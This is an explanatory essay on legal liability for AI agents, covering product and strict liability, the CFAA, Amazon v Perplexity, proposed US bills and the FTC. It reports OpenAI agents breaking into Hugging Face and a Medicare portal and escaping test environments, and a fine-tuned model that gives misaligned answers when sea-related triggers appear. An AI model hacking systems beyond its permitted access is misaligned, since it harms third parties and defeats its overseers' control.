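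American law also distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect because it departs from the maker's design. Copies of a trained model are identical, and there is no design for most of its behaviour to depart from, so complaints will usually be about the design or the warnings. In many states, a claimant alleging a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. That makes the claim more like a negligence claim, but the claimant doesn't have to explain the model's weights. The alternative could be better training data, or an agent that can't delete records without approval.

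US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, have introduced a bill called the AI LEAD Act. According to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, it would classify AI systems as products and allow product liability claims against them.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after sale. The maker of Matthias's robot dog, which learned to gallop and ran into a child, would therefore find it hard to escape liability by arguing that the dog had changed since it left the factory.

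Under the directive, opacity can help the injured person. The court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer then has to prove otherwise.

Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can exclude this defence in some circumstances. A developer couldn't rely on it merely because nobody can find unwanted behaviour by reading a network's weights, since ordinary tests often reveal such behaviour. The defence would be more plausible for a model like the one trained on poisonous fish recipes, which gave misaligned answers mainly when a question mentioned the sea or fishing.

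The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

### Strict liability

Product liability is one form of strict liability, or liability without fault. The best-known English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir for his mill in Lancashire. They found disused mine shafts on the site and didn't seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby mine.

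The judges held Rylands liable for the flood even though he hadn't caused it deliberately or negligently. They reasoned that people who bring something onto their land that is likely to do damage if it escapes must keep it in at their own risk. The House of Lords limited this rule to "non-natural" uses of land. To apply it, a court has to establish what the defendant kept there, whether it escaped and what damage it did. The court doesn't have to find that anyone was careless or that the thing that escaped had intentions.

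English courts have confined the rule in Rylands v Fletcher to damage to land, and require that the defendant could have foreseen damage of that type. This limits how the rule could apply to an AI agent that gets out of a test environment, though the agent looks similar to the water that escaped from the reservoir in that case. Australia's High Court abandoned the rule as a separate doctrine in 1994, so it wouldn't help the agency whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent broke into. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and might or might not include the testing of hacking agents.

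Strict liability also affects how much a company uses a risky machine. Take the company that expects £20,000 of harm in every 1,000 runs of its agent and can halve this by spending £4,000 on human approval. Suppose that those runs earn it £12,000 before these costs. A company that takes this precaution isn't negligent, so under a negligence rule it doesn't pay for the remaining £10,000 of harm:

profit under negligence: £12,000 − £4,000 = £8,000

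profit under strict liability: £12,000 − £4,000 − £10,000 = −£2,000

Under a negligence rule, the company keeps running the agent even though the costs and the harm exceed the earnings by £2,000, whereas under strict liability it stops or looks for a cheaper way to prevent the harm. Strict liability can discourage worthwhile activity if the agent has benefits the company can't charge for. If the same runs also gave the public £5,000 worth of free medical research, stopping them would be a loss overall.

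LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, has recommended strict liability for AI developers and deployers for serious physical injuries or deaths connected with AI cyberattacks. Strict liability would apply if an agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died as a result, but not if it only copied a company's data.

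### A hack that nobody ordered

Ohm made this proposal in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, the journalist Derek Johnson (2026) quotes him as saying that reports on the Hugging Face breach would read "like a criminal indictment" if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

Replacing an employee with an AI agent makes a big difference in law. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. An employee who broke into Hugging Face on purpose could be guilty, and prosecutors could usually charge the employer too if the employee did it as part of the job. But an AI agent isn't an employee, so if nobody ordered the hack, there may be no person who committed the offence. Roll Call's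 *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports Ohm's warning that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking law in some cases.

*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) likewise says that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he wouldn't rely on the current CFAA for these cases. Under the department's policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI didn't link the breach to its agents until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

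Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, thinks companies are losing the excuse that they didn't know what their agents could do. He told Johnson that only the first company whose agents carried out a break-in could use it. His argument shows that later companies knew the risk, but not that they intended a break-in.

Prosecutors might try a different part of the CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(B), which mentions recklessness. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), an alert by lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggests that a company could be liable under it for deliberately disabling safeguards while leaving a connection to outside networks. A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, objects that even this offence requires intentional access as well as reckless damage.

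The objection seems right. This offence covers someone who breaks into a hospital's computer on purpose and carelessly crashes it, but it doesn't clearly cover someone who carelessly lets an agent break in, because that person was careless about the access itself.

The logs of the Hugging Face breach are some evidence that the agents had aims, at least under the formal definitions discussed earlier. But the CFAA requires a person who intentionally gains access, so proving that an agent had the missing intent wouldn't by itself make anyone guilty. The blog post rejects treating the model as the one who intended the break-in, because that would in effect make it a legal person.

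A federal appeals court took a similar view of the statute in August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its website, then sued under the CFAA and won a temporary ban.

The appeals court lifted the ban. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore had to decide who had used the tool to access Amazon's computers. It concluded that the customer had, because Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's. The judges were also reluctant to interpret the statute broadly because courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

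People usually say that AI has no intent in order to keep its makers responsible, but Perplexity used the claim to direct attention away from itself. It argued that its assistant was only software with no intent apart from what the user directed, so any intent belonged to the user. Amazon stressed the assistant's autonomy because it wanted the court to attribute the assistant's actions to Perplexity, whose servers guided it.

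This ruling would help OpenAI less than it helped Perplexity, because OpenAI itself, rather than a customer, was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A court could still find that OpenAI gained access through its tools but that nobody at the company did so intentionally. Smith also left open whether Perplexity might be liable if it had more control over the assistant, or under tort law, which covers civil claims such as negligence.

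### Recklessness and missing safeguards

Hawley and another Democratic senator, Chris Murphy, announced a bill on 1 October to deal with the problem of intent. According to MeriTalk, their AI Agent Accountability Act would do three things:

- apply parts of the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss";
- make developers criminally and civilly liable if they fail to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack;
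- let the federal and state attorneys general sue to block hacking offences by developers and operators.

The first of these is ambiguous as MeriTalk words it, because "recklessly" seems to describe the agent. To be reckless, someone normally has to be aware of a serious risk and take it without good reason. If a court had to find that an agent was reckless, it would face the question about machine minds that the bill could otherwise avoid. Hawley is clearer in an article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he says that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way".

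The Hugging Face breach shows how much depends on the standard that a law uses:

| Standard | What someone has to prove about the company | How it might apply to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Somebody meant to gain access without permission | Nothing suggests that anyone did |
| Recklessness | Somebody knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Some staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled a later warning didn't know everything |
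| Missing safeguards | The company had reason to know its agents could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack, with safeguards switched off |
| Strict liability | Nothing about its knowledge or care | It would matter only whether the agents caused damage that the rule covers |

Proving recklessness could be hard if one employee knew about the risk and another made the decision. Some American courts have added together what different employees knew, but others have refused. The rule about safeguards partly avoids this problem because "had reason to know" doesn't require proof that any particular person knew.

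OpenAI could still argue about what was reasonable, since a company can't measure a model's hacking ability while preventing it from hacking anything. But the company can isolate the test properly and monitor the agents.

Critics could fairly object to sending people to prison for failing to notice something they had reason to know. Criminal law usually requires more than that, with exceptions such as some food safety and pollution rules. A compromise would use the "reason to know" standard for compensation and require recklessness for prison.

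News reports disagree about whether the senators had formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse wrote the next day that they had announced plans to. The bill wasn't law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) discussed what would happen if it passed. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

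### The White House, the FTC and other bills

President Donald Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. The day before Ohm testified, AI executives met Trump at the White House and signed safety commitments that he described as "morally binding", according to Roll Call. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that the companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound, Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. If Trump succeeds in preventing new regulation, courts and regulators will have to rely on existing law when an agent causes harm.

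On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and Ohm thinks the ban could apply to harm from AI agents. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company, or its agent, intended the injury.

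Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told a panel in October that the law would focus on what companies did: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports the remark and the panel's warning that existing law won't give a straightforward answer in every case. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair practices. It usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its practices, and can seek fines if the company disobeys.

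Members of Congress have also proposed laws to prevent harm, rather than assign liability for it afterwards. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their most advanced systems. Such duties could also help claimants in court by giving them a specific precaution that the developer failed to take.

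CyberScoop describes a bill that would require companies providing AI agents to link each one to the identity of its human operator. This would help people harmed by an agent find out whom to sue when they don't know whose it was.

More proposals followed in October. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes a House Democrat's draft proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a bill on AI risk management from three Democratic senators.

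The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democratic co-author of the Frontier Act has been rewriting it to expand safety incident reporting and may go ahead without her Republican partner. But Trump can veto bills, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

### Contracts that pass liability on

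AI companies can also shift liability by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Terms like these can't take away the rights of a victim who never agreed to them. Suppose a clinic's AI agent damages a supplier's database, and a court orders the developer to pay the supplier $70,000 and the clinic to pay $30,000. The supplier can collect the $70,000 regardless of the developer's terms. But if those terms require the clinic to reimburse the developer, the clinic ends up paying the whole $100,000.

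The court divided the damages according to fault, but the contract undoes that division. It also weakens the developer's incentive to fix the model, which only the developer can retrain. The clinic can refuse the terms, buy insurance or ask for a lower price, but it may have little bargaining power. It also can't judge the risk well unless the developer shares its test results.

The EU directive prevents companies from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to the people it protects. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act has a part headed "Unconscionable liability limitations", according to the table of contents on Congress.wiki. Until American lawmakers pass a similar rule, a deployer could sign away much of the protection it would get if a court found the developer mainly at fault. Writing in December in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still sees essential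 gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

### Liability without a theory of minds

Until 1846, English law could punish a cart or an animal that killed someone. A coroner's jury could declare it a "deodand", which meant that the owner had to give it up or pay its value. After a train ran into a landslip near Reading in 1841 and killed several passengers, a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and wagons. The jury did this to make the railway company pay, not because it thought the locomotive had bad intentions.

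A modern court's decision that an AI agent is a tool is equally weak evidence about the agent's mind. The word "whoever" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) includes corporations, which have no brains, and excludes Perplexity's assistant, regardless of what goes on inside it. According to Stockopedia, one of the judges at the hearing in the Amazon case asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court decided the appeal without answering the question.
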